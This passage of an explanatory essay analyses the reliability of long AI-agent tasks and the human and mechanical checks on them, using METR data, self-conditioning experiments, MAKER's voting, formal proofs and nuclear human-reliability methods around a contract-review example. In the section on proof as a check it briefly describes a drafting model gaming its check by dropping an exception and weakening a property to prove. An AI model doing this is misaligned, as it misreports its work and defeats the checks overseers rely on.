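METR's tasks also differ from the work the product rule describes best. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit, so it would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Checking a thousand unrelated clauses would presumably count the same way. But if the client needs all thousand checks to be right, they form a chain, and the errors can still add up.

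### Does a falling hazard mean fewer errors later on?

A Weibull *k* below 1 can mean that an agent becomes safer as it works, perhaps because it has understood the task by then, but it can also arise because difficult tasks tend to fail early. In the earlier example, a model made no errors on 90 percent of contracts and erred on 10 percent of clauses in the rest. Its average error rate is 1 percent at the first clause. By the twenty-first clause, most of the difficult contracts have failed, and the rate among all contracts still free of errors is 0.13 percent. The hazard has fallen by a factor of more than seven, although the model's error rate has not changed on any contract.

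Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the problem is general. A Weibull curve with a falling hazard, like the ones fitted to METR's data, could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard, as long as some tasks are harder than others. METR's tasks do differ in difficulty, even when they are similar in length. METR reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

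Zhao learns more by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult two-hour task, but if the hazard rises, succeeding twice at the shorter task is more likely. In METR's newer data, the main analysis pointed to a rising hazard for nine of the ten leading models. But when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had measured rather than estimated, the result was no longer clear for any of them.

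Even the repeated runs can't show whether the agent gets worse as it goes along, because they record only whether it finished. It might fail more often on two-hour tasks than on one-hour tasks because the longer tasks are harder from the first minute. A researcher has to look at individual steps to find out.

### Experiments on long execution

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or prior knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out known instructions incorrectly. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

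In one test, seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters were told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50 percent chance of having made no errors. At a constant success rate of 99 percent per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50 percent through turn 68, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew longer.

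To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still somewhat below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Models of more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone but still made more errors after seeing wrong answers.

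Removing earlier turns from the model's context reduced self-conditioning, and Qwen3 models that reason before they answer showed none, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling models to verify their own answers did not completely solve the problem.

Reasoning also let models complete much longer chains in a single turn. The researchers looked for the largest number of words each model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

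| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5 completed a 2,176-step addition task with 80 percent success, which by the product rule implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Several large models that answered without reasoning couldn't complete more than six steps. The task is artificial, and a model can add the numbers in any order, so GPT-5's result wouldn't carry over to 2,176 steps of legal analysis.

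Zhao's experiments, published in November 2026, show that reasoning doesn't remove every cause of a rising error rate. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, 100 chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and each version was run eight times. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps reduced the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

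Most of Qwen3-8B's loss of accuracy came from the longer lists of numbers in its instructions, although these added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate fell back to roughly the level of a short chain. Both models tested are small and date from 2025, so the effect could be quite different in size in the strongest current models.

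These results matter when a firm applies error probabilities measured on short extracts to longer documents. A firm that measures its model's error rate on ten-page contracts and scales it up to sixty pages assumes that the first ten pages of a long contract are as easy for the model as a ten-page contract. It can test this by giving the model the same ten pages alone and within the full contract, then comparing the errors on those pages. If the model does worse with the full contract, splitting the work may help, provided someone checks the information carried from one part to the next.

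### Are long tasks doomed?

The product rule is the basis of a well-known argument that AI systems will never do long tasks reliably. Sinha and colleagues trace its assumptions to a 2023 presentation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which has a slide called "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces text one token at a time, each based on what came before.) In general form the argument runs:

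1. A long task has many steps, and all of them must end up right.
2. On each step the model has at least some fixed probability *e* of making an error, whatever happened before.
3. Nobody repairs an error once the model has made it.
4. The probability of success is therefore at most (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and self-conditioning doesn't weaken it, since an error rate that rises after mistakes makes failure more likely. But the argument doesn't establish how long a task has to be before it becomes hopeless. With one error in 100 steps, a chain of 1,000 steps almost never succeeds, while with one in 10,000 it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Even if Premise 2 is true of every model, models could still do most of the work a law firm does.

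The same argument would also imply that people rarely succeed at long projects. Even at one error in 1,000, the low end of HRA's range for skilled actions, a project of 5,000 actions would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. People regularly complete such projects because they reread their work, test it, ask colleagues and fix the errors they find. Premise 3 is therefore false for people, and it is also the premise most likely to be false for AI systems.

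A chain is more likely to succeed if someone catches a share *c* of errors immediately, before they affect anything else, perhaps by comparing several attempts at each step. This lowers the rate of uncaught errors per step from *e* to *e*(1 − *c*). With *e* = 0.01 and *c* = 0.9, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 37. The chance of success still approaches zero as the chain gets longer, but it takes about ten times as many steps to fall as far.

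Suppose instead that an error can wait. At each step, correct work goes wrong with probability *e*, and faulty work gets repaired with probability *r*. After many steps, the probability that the work is in good order settles at

*r* / (*e* + *r*).

With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, this is 91 percent after either 100 or 10,000 steps. The task can be any length without becoming hopeless, even though the model makes errors as often as before.

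METR's results are hard to explain if agents make frequent errors that go unrepaired. If an agent had a 1 percent chance of making a fatal error for each minute a task takes a person, it would complete a 40-hour task about three times in 100 billion attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time must either err far less often or repair most of its errors. Kwa and colleagues saw some signs of repair in the records of failed runs. Newer models adapted to their mistakes more often, while an older GPT-4 model tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

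Some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending the client a wrong summary that it acts on the same day. If just one error in 100 is irreparable, the probability of avoiding all such errors over n steps in the example is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 37 percent at 10,000 steps. The compounding argument applies fully to these errors, so a firm has good reason to limit the number of irreversible actions and to apply its strictest checks before them.

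The value of *r* also depends on whether anything reveals the error. When a program crashes, a coding agent can tell that something is wrong. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled more when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information themselves. The missing exception in the contract review causes no visible failure, and someone would have to look for it, so *r* for that error may be close to zero however many steps remain before the senior lawyer signs.

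## Recovery: catching and correcting errors

An error does no harm if someone recovers from it, which means detecting that something is wrong, understanding what it is, and correcting it in time. In the contract review, the lawyer might notice that the draft never mentions Schedule 4, work out that the schedule limits the client's right to leave, and fix the summary before it goes out. She could also fail at any of these steps. For example, she might see the schedule but take it for boilerplate, or understand what it does only after the client has read the summary.

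### The recovery formula

Let *d* be the probability that a check detects an error that is present, so that the miss probability is 1 − *d*. Let *u* be the probability that the checker then understands the error, and *t* the probability that she then corrects it in time. The probability of recovery is

*R* = *d* × *u* × *t*,

and if the work is wrong with probability *e* before the check, the probability of an uncorrected error is

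*e*(1 − *R*).

With *e* = 0.1, *d* = 0.8, *u* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.95, *R* is about 0.68, and 32 summaries in 1,000 still contain the error. An analyst who considered only detection would have predicted 20. Because *R* is the product of *d*, *u* and *t*, it can't exceed the lowest of the three. If half the corrections come too late, even perfect reading can't raise *R* above 0.5.

A check can also spoil work that was right. If it does so with probability *s*, the total probability of failure is

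*e*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *e*)*s*.

From the earlier figures for a lawyer who overrides a correct draft, *s* is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which brings the total to 41 errors in 1,000. The check is still well worth having, since it removes 68 errors and adds 9. But if a better model gets only 1 percent of drafts wrong and the lawyer's habits stay the same, her check removes about 7 errors in 1,000 and adds about 10. The check adds as many errors as it removes when the model's error rate is *s*/(*R* + *s*), or 1.4 percent here. This comparison treats all errors as equally serious. A missed exception probably harms the client more than a clumsy correction, so a firm should weight the two by their consequences before dropping a check.

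Recovery is easy to count twice because the HEP for the lawyer's check is already 1 − *R*. The IDHEAS-ECA estimate of 0.20 therefore corresponds to an *R* of 0.80. A further recovery factor makes sense only for a separate check, such as the senior lawyer's review, and its size depends on how often the two lawyers miss the same errors.

### Checkers in THERP

THERP calls the use of one person to check another "human redundancy", borrowing the engineers' word for spare equipment. The October 1980 draft of the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, which Swain and Guttmann issued for comment before the final 1983 edition, gives different figures for different kinds of check. One table covers people who check someone else's work, and another covers operators and maintainers who check valves that others have set. A separate chapter covers inspection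 rounds on foot and distinguishes between ordinary rounds, rounds with special instructions and rounds with a formal checklist.

The draft also has a separate table for failures of administrative control, meaning the rules and supervision that are supposed to get prescribed work done. This matters for recovery because errors get through when a prescribed check is skipped. If the senior lawyer signs 5 percent of summaries unread and misses 20 percent of the errors in those she reads, her probability of missing an error is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. Better training would reduce the 20 percent figure but probably not the 5 percent.

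For inspection rounds, the handbook gives a declining probability that the same person will recognise a faulty item on successive days. Someone who walked past a wrongly set valve on Monday is less likely to notice it on Tuesday. Similarly, when a lawyer rereads a draft she has already approved, her second reading should get less credit than her first.

THERP's error probabilities are a poor fit for the lawyer, mainly because most of them concern actions that follow a rule. A worker who checks a valve knows beforehand that it should be open, but the lawyer has to read the contract to find out what the summary should contain. Bell and Swain acknowledge that there is relatively little information on errors of interpretation. They also list the conditions under which the handbook's probabilities apply unless it states otherwise: normal operations, an optimal level of stress, about average administrative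 control, and qualified staff with at least six months in the job. A law firm might meet all of these conditions. Experiments with people who check AI output are a better source for her miss probability, and the values used here are only illustrations.

### Where to put the check

Suppose a model carries out 20 steps, each with an error probability of 0.01, and all 20 have to be right. By the product rule, the chance of at least one error without a check is 18 percent. A firm could check the finished work once or check each step as the model completes it. If each arrangement lets the firm correct 80 percent of the errors, both give the same result:

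1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)²⁰ ≈ 0.039.

Twenty checks are therefore better than one only if they catch a larger share of the errors. They probably do, because someone checking step 7 has only that step and its input to examine, while the finished summary may show little of step 7. The table shows how much this could matter.

| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Finished work wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 18% |
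| One check at the end | 50% | 9.5% |
| One check at the end | 80% | 3.9% |
| A check after each step | 80% | 3.9% |
| A check after each step | 95% | 1.0% |

Early checks also leave more time for corrections. In a 20-step task where each step builds on the one before, someone who discovers at the end that step 7 was wrong has to redo steps 7 to 20. If errors are equally likely at every step, finding one at the end means redoing 10.5 steps on average, compared with one step if someone catches it immediately. An hour before a deadline, that difference could decide whether the correction is finished in time.

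An error that spreads through later steps is easier to detect in a final check but harder to repair. Suppose the model misreads one date, and four later statements are wrong as a result. If the lawyer has an 80 percent chance of noticing each of them, she will almost certainly notice at least one. If she traces it back to the date, she can fix all four. But if she corrects only the statements she notices, the chance that she fixes all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent.

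More checks also mean more chances to spoil correct work. Suppose each of the 20 checks catches 80 percent of errors. If each check also has a 0.2 percent chance of spoiling a correct step, the probability that the finished work is wrong rises from 3.9 to 7.7 percent. A firm that checks every step therefore needs checks that very rarely spoil correct ones.

When a firm can add only one check, that check should look for errors that no existing check can catch. In the earlier calculation for the contract review, about 4 percent of summaries were misleading, half because the lawyer had framed the question wrongly and half because she had missed an error in the draft. Halving her miss probability would reduce this to 3 percent. A short call to the client to confirm the question would reduce it to 2.2 percent if it caught 90 percent of badly framed questions, and would probably take less time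 than reading the contract again.

### Voting on a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* takes checking after each step to its extreme. MAKER's puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, needs 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system works like this:

1. It gives the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
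2. It throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It counts identical answers and keeps asking until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to a fresh call to the model, which works out the next move.

Voting skips the middle event of recovery, which is understanding what went wrong. Disagreement between votes reveals the error, and the winning answer replaces it.

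Let *p* be the probability that a single answer is correct. The researchers assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers are the same and so compete as one. The correct answer then wins with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ].

If *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 100 million steps. The table applies the formula to the whole task and shows the lead needed for a 95 percent chance of no errors.

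| Single answers correct | Lead needed (*k*) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

A model with a 10 percent error rate needs only about three times as many votes as one with a 0.1 percent error rate. If a model is right half the time or less, no lead in votes is enough. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. The researchers set the required lead, *k*, to 3 and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models they compared.

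Voting on larger pieces of work is much more expensive. If each answer covers 100 steps, it is correct only when all 100 are right, so the system needs many more attempts before enough answers match. By the researchers' formulas, running a model that gets 99 percent of steps right would cost about twice as much with votes on blocks of 100 steps as with votes on single steps, and about 17,000 times as much with votes on blocks of 1,000.

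All of this assumes that errors on different votes are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random steps, two runs of GPT-4.1 mini never failed on the same step. But in the full task, one step took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers the researchers print for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk of a stack for the top one. Strict rules for discarding overlong or misformatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. About 10 percent of answers over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 shorter ones. The correct answer eventually won on every step, but if the model had preferred a wrong answer on some step, more voting would have made that answer more likely to win.

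The algorithm also needs answers that a program can compare. The required format allows only one way to write "move disk 2 from the third peg to the second", so identical votes are easy to count. But two good summaries of a contract will differ in almost every sentence, so no summary would get a second vote. The researchers suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that judgement can also be wrong.

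Debate between models doesn't avoid the difficulty. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which presents a mathematical theory of error correction between agents, excludes debate in general because the messages can be both persuasive and confidently wrong. It covers debate only when each round ends with a definite test, such as whether an answer satisfies a constraint.

A law firm could instead break the review into questions with short answers, such as "How many days' notice must the client give?" or "Does Schedule 4 limit clause 12?" Suppose there are forty questions and the model answers each correctly 98 percent of the time. If it answers each question once, the chance of at least one error is 55 percent. Repeating each question until one answer leads by two votes reduces that to under 2 percent, provided the errors are independent. But if nobody included a question about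 Schedule 4, the review would still miss the exception, even if every vote were unanimous.

MAKER avoided this last problem because its prompts gave the model a complete strategy, which it only had to carry out. In a smaller experiment, models decided how to break up multiplication problems and voted on the breakdown as well. The system solved every five-digit problem and about 95 percent of the six-digit ones. Anyone can check the answer to a multiplication problem, however, so this is only a modest step towards work in which people disagree about what the questions are.

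### Proof as a check

A formal proof can replace repeated attempts with a single check that covers every case. Someone writes a property in a language that a computer can process, and a model searches for a proof that a program has that property. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the model makes up nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The probability of missing an error in the proof is close to zero.

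Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which its model Claude produced in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes, but can try only some of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the tests into properties to prove, and Claude proved that the test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on every input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks and uncovered bugs, which Claude patched.

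The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries. They assume a program that does one thing at a time on a mathematical model of Linux and a particular kind of chip. They only rule out crashes, so the libraries may have other bugs. For example, a library could decompress a file without crashing and still return the wrong contents.

A program with proofs can still have bugs in the parts the proofs don't cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes a test of a program with proofs in Lean, another proof language. Over 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors, but the test found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. This is good evidence for the value of the proofs and of testing the parts they leave out.

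Someone must therefore check that the property is the right one. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Its agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the chip behaves. Nobody has to read the proof, but if the specifications or descriptions are wrong, it may guarantee the wrong thing.

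Those lines can take more human effort than the proofs. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the software company Succinct, reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was the main human bottleneck. Succinct's staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a person could read and check them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications. They work for a company that sells verification services, but Succinct's experience supports their claim.

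In the recovery formula, a proof reduces the probability that the program violates its specification almost to zero, but it doesn't change the probability that the specification is wrong. If there is a 5 percent chance that the specification omits something important, the chance that the verified program lacks it could be as high as 5 percent, however reliable the proof checker is.

Proof also offers some protection against a model that games its check. In the earlier example, the drafting model dropped a badly scanned exception so that every remaining quotation would match. Similarly, a model could weaken the property it has to prove. Chaudhuri and colleagues' system prevents this by accepting a proof only if it matches an already approved specification. A firm can take the same precaution without formal proof by forbidding the drafting model to change the list of things a summary must contain.

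### Which professional tasks allow such checks

Voting requires answers that a program can compare, and proof requires a definition of correctness that someone can write beforehand. Few professional tasks meet either condition as a whole, but many have parts that do.

| Work | What a mechanical check could establish | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Every payment matches an invoice, and the totals agree | Whether the supplier did the work |
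| Software | The program never crashes on inputs up to a set size | Whether it does what its users need |
| Prescribing | The dose is within the permitted range | Whether the patient needs the drug |
| Contract review | Every quotation appears in the contract | Whether the summary misleads the client |

In the contract review, an ordinary program can check quotations by searching the contract for each quoted passage, so the firm doesn't need a second model for this. The program will flag every passage that isn't there, but also accurate quotations from badly scanned pages. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are wrong, and in a fifth of those the only error is an invented or altered quotation. A perfect quotation check, followed by a correct repair, reduces the error rate from 10 to 8 percent, and the remaining errors include the missing exception.

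The firm could make omissions easier to catch by requiring the draft to include an entry for every clause and schedule in the contract, stating either how it affects the right to leave or that it has no effect. A program can then detect a missing entry with near certainty. The model might still write "Schedule 4: no effect", and no program can determine whether that is right. But the lawyer could compare that statement with the schedule, which is much easier than noticing that something is missing.

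## When one failure makes the next more likely

Suppose the lawyer and the senior lawyer would each miss 10 percent of the errors in a draft when checking alone. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of errors get past both of them. If the senior lawyer misses exactly the errors that the lawyer missed, 10 percent get past both, and the second check catches nothing new. Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes. The HRA term for the link between their failures is dependence.

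### THERP's five levels

An analyst using THERP starts with the basic HEP, the error probability of a step considered alone. The analyst then adjusts it to get the conditional HEP, the error probability of the step given that an earlier step has failed. To do this, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. In the table, *k* is the basic HEP of the second check, and both checks miss 10 percent of errors when done alone.

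| Dependence | Conditional HEP | Value for *k* = 0.1 | Errors that both checks miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.229 | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10% |

All five equations have the same form, as Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*:

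conditional HEP = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*,

where *a*, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that the second check merely repeats the first in a share *a* of cases and is a fresh look in the rest.

When dependence is high, the second checker's skill makes little difference. If training halved the senior lawyer's basic HEP from 0.1 to 0.05, her conditional HEP would fall only from 0.55 to 0.525. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate, without the training, would lower it to 0.229. A firm with two closely linked checks therefore gains more by making them less dependent than by improving the second one.

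THERP illustrates the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it up again in the same direction, dependence is high. Adding upwards the second time makes it low, but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If the person waits a day and starts afresh, errors in arithmetic are practically independent, but errors of interpretation will probably recur, because an ambiguous instruction is likely to be misread the same way again. Similarly, a lawyer who rereads her summary the next morning may spot a wrong date, but she will probably interpret an ambiguous clause as she did before.

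Dependence between failures can lower the risk as well as raise it. When every step has to be right, as with the twenty clauses, errors that cluster spoil fewer pieces of work. Dependence raises the risk when harm requires several failures at once, which is the situation people add checks to create.

Repeated errors can also reveal their shared cause. In another THERP example, a technician sets up his test equipment wrongly and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. He adjusts the first without suspicion. The developers judged that if the second also needed adjusting, he would become suspicious nine times in ten and recheck his equipment. They used this estimate directly because none of the five levels of dependence fitted, and they advised analysts to prefer real data to the equations when available.

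### Three kinds of link

The five levels describe how strong a link is but not what causes it. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) distinguishes three sources of dependence.

The first is the order of events. An event tree may lead to a second step only if the first one fails. For example, the lawyer returns to a finished draft only if the second model flags a quotation. The order determines whether she does the step but doesn't by itself change how likely she is to get it wrong, so the analyst can use the basic HEP.

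Two steps can also fail for the same reason. A badly scanned schedule may confuse both the model and the lawyer, although neither affects the other. The model's failure is then evidence that the scan is bad, so it raises the estimated probability that the lawyer will fail too.

Finally, a first failure can worsen the conditions for the second step. If the draft gets the notice period, the parties and the governing law wrong, the lawyer may spend fifty minutes of her hour correcting them, leaving ten for the schedules. A fluent draft can do similar harm by influencing what she looks for.

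These links need different remedies. Extra time would help the lawyer with the bad draft but not with the illegible schedule, for which the firm needs a better scan.

Cheng and colleagues apply the idea of a shared cause to reactor operators who have to open steam valves by hand after a loss of power. Stress and poor teamwork could make the operators misunderstand the procedure and work on the wrong component. If they communicate the procedure correctly, that is evidence that they are working well together, so the estimated probability of working on the wrong component falls slightly, from 0.000457 to 0.000447.

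The researchers overstate even this small effect. When they updated the probability of poor teamwork, they divided by 1 instead of by the probability of the success they observed, about 0.987. That probability of poor teamwork should fall from 0.438 to 0.436, not to the 0.430 they report. The method is still useful because, unlike a label such as "moderate", it shows why one probability changes another.

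### When some documents are harder than others

A shared cause can make two checks look much better on paper than they are. Suppose 10 percent of a firm's documents are hard, perhaps because they are long and badly scanned. The model makes an error in 50 percent of the hard documents and 5 percent of the easy ones. The lawyer misses 60 percent of the errors in hard documents and 10 percent of those in easy ones. Within each group, her misses are independent of the model's errors. The probability that a document contains an error that she misses is

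0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0345, or 3.45 percent.

The model's average error probability is 9.5 percent, and the lawyer's average miss probability across all documents is 15 percent. An analyst who knew only these averages would multiply them and get 1.43 percent, less than half the true figure.

The calculation is wrong because the model's errors are concentrated in hard documents, which are a tenth of the total but contain 53 percent of the errors. As a result, the lawyer misses 36 percent of the model's errors. In THERP's terms, *a* is (0.363 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15), or about 0.25, which lies between moderate and high dependence. This dependence can arise even if the lawyer and the model do not influence each other.

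A firm that tests its lawyers by planting errors in randomly chosen drafts will measure a miss probability of about 15 percent, which is far too optimistic. It should instead use errors the model really made, or plant errors mostly in the kinds of document where the model tends to fail.

If the firm can recognise hard documents beforehand, it can give them their own branch of the event tree, and multiplying the probabilities within each branch is then correct. It can also focus its effort on those documents. Halving the lawyer's miss probability on hard documents would reduce joint failures from 3.45 to 1.95 percent, while halving it on easy ones would reduce them only to 3.2 percent.

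Even if nobody can tell in advance which documents are hard, finding an error in a draft makes it more likely that the document is one of them. Before the lawyer starts, a document has a 10 percent chance of being hard. Once she finds an error, the chance rises to about 33 percent, because she catches 2 errors in hard documents for about every 4 in easy ones. She should therefore read the rest of that draft more carefully, not relax because the check has worked.

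### Where the five levels come from

The numbers in THERP's equations have stayed the same for over forty years. Yang and Park write that the numbers never had a documented technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available. The developers did record that they considered placing low, moderate and high dependence at 25, 50 and 75 percent, but rejected this because the jump from zero to low was too large. They wanted levels that gave believable answers, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't give the numbers an empirical basis.

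Later methods mostly kept THERP's numbers. Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events* reports that SPAR-H and other methods adopted versions of THERP's approach, and that the nuclear industry had not adopted any of the alternatives.

Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from experimental records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power. They used students because professionals rarely made errors on the simplified simulator. For each of eight pairs of actions, they compared how often students failed both actions with how often students failed the first. The eight estimates of *a* ranged from about 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level of 14 percent.

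This is weak evidence that THERP's levels are too low. Each pair in the published table had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and one of the estimates of 100 percent rests on a single student who failed both actions. A pair with no joint failures would have an estimate of zero, so if the researchers left such pairs out, the range is skewed upwards.

The choice of *k* is a further problem. *k* is the probability that a student would fail the second action without any influence from earlier ones, which the researchers couldn't observe. They assumed 0.001, SPAR-H's standard value for an action. But the students failed the first action of each pair between 6 and 33 percent of the time, so their true basic HEPs were probably much higher. For the pair with the lowest estimate of *a*, students who failed the first action failed the second 20 percent of the time. If *k* were 0.1,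 that estimate would fall from 20 to 11 percent, and if *k* were 0.2, it would be zero. Some of the apparent dependence may therefore just reflect the students' high error rate.

A law firm could get better data fairly cheaply. Suppose it collects 200 past drafts, each with one known error, and two lawyers check all of them separately. Each lawyer misses 40 errors, including 20 that both miss. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 8. The second lawyer's basic HEP is 40/200 = 0.2 and her conditional HEP is 20/40 = 0.5, so *a* is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or about 0.38. Because the lawyers work separately, this measures only the effect of shared causes. The firm would need another set of drafts, on which the second lawyer can see the first one's approval, to find out whether seeing it makes the second check worse.

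### Judging whether two steps are linked

Without such data, analysts have to judge dependence from the circumstances. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* by Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its newer method, lists five possible links between two actions: they serve the same function or system, happen close together in time, involve the same people, occur in the same location or use the same procedure. If none applies, the analyst treats the actions as independent.

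The lawyer's check and the senior lawyer's review have at least one of these links, since both are meant to stop a misleading summary. They are also close in time if both happen in the last hour before a deadline. Kichline and colleagues consider the effect of timing negligible if people have at least four times as long as the second action needs. For a senior review that takes fifteen minutes, that would be an hour.

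A shared procedure can be much worse. Kichline and colleagues assume complete dependence if both actions use the same procedure, the first probably failed because of a fault in it, and nobody has a chance to recover in between. Suppose the firm wrote the model's instruction and the lawyers' checklist from the same template, which doesn't mention schedules. A lawyer who follows the checklist will then miss what the model missed. Asking her to be more careful won't help, because she is already following it.

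Analysts disagree about what to assume before looking at the details. According to Hamza, good-practice guidance for nuclear analysts makes high dependence the default for a first screening. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, argue that independence is normal between whole human failure events, as opposed to the small actions within them, and that analysts should justify assuming dependence. In their view, dependence arises when people persistently misunderstand the situation, so someone who understands it but turns the wrong switch is no more likely to fail at the next task.

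Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor that was losing cooling water during a shutdown. If the operators didn't believe the water level was falling, they would have 70 minutes to pump in more water before the core was damaged. Well before then, the cooling pumps would start to malfunction and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly conclude that this new information would correct the operators' understanding, so the second action is independent of the first failure.

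This argument is persuasive for the reactor but supports the opposite conclusion for the contract review. A missing exception sets off no alarm, and the senior lawyer gets a tidy summary with a colleague's approval, which can only confirm the mistaken impression. For errors of omission in AI drafts, it seems safer to assume dependence until someone can identify information that would break it, such as a client's email mentioning Schedule 4 or a list of schedules that the draft never cites.

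SPAR-H also has a rule for several people checking the same work. Whaley and Kelly restrict it to checkers who stand over the worker's shoulder and whose relationship makes them likely to trust the work. The second checker is then at least moderately dependent and the third at least highly dependent. If each would miss 10 percent of errors alone, and the first checker is independent of the worker, all three miss

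0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55 ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percent.

If the three checks failed independently, multiplying their failure probabilities would give 0.1 percent. The third checker catches less than half of the errors the first two miss, so a firm considering a fourth checker would probably do better to change how one of the existing checks works.

An analyst can also count dependence twice. If both lawyers' HEPs already include a multiplier for the same tight deadline, adjusting for that deadline again would overstate the risk. Whaley and Kelly recommend adjusting only for links that the performance shaping factors don't already cover.

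### Floors on joint probabilities

Multiplying several small probabilities can produce an implausibly low one. Five checks that each miss 5 percent of errors would together miss about three in ten million if they were independent. Nuclear analysts guard against this by setting a minimum value for the joint probability of several human failures.

*Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces these minimum bounds to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission guide. The guide suggested that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 0.00001 without justification, because random events such as a heart attack are hard to rule out. Later guidance sometimes relaxed this to 0.000001. Presley and colleagues acknowledge that neither value has a particular technical basis.

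A floor keeps dangerous combinations visible and allows for causes that no method covers, such as a poor safety culture. But it also makes a sequence with five chances of recovery look no safer than one with two, and it doesn't show what to improve. It can also inflate the total. If the same heart attack would cause failure in two sequences, applying the floor to each counts it twice. Presley and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the floor out of the main calculation and adding it afterwards to see whether it would change the decision.

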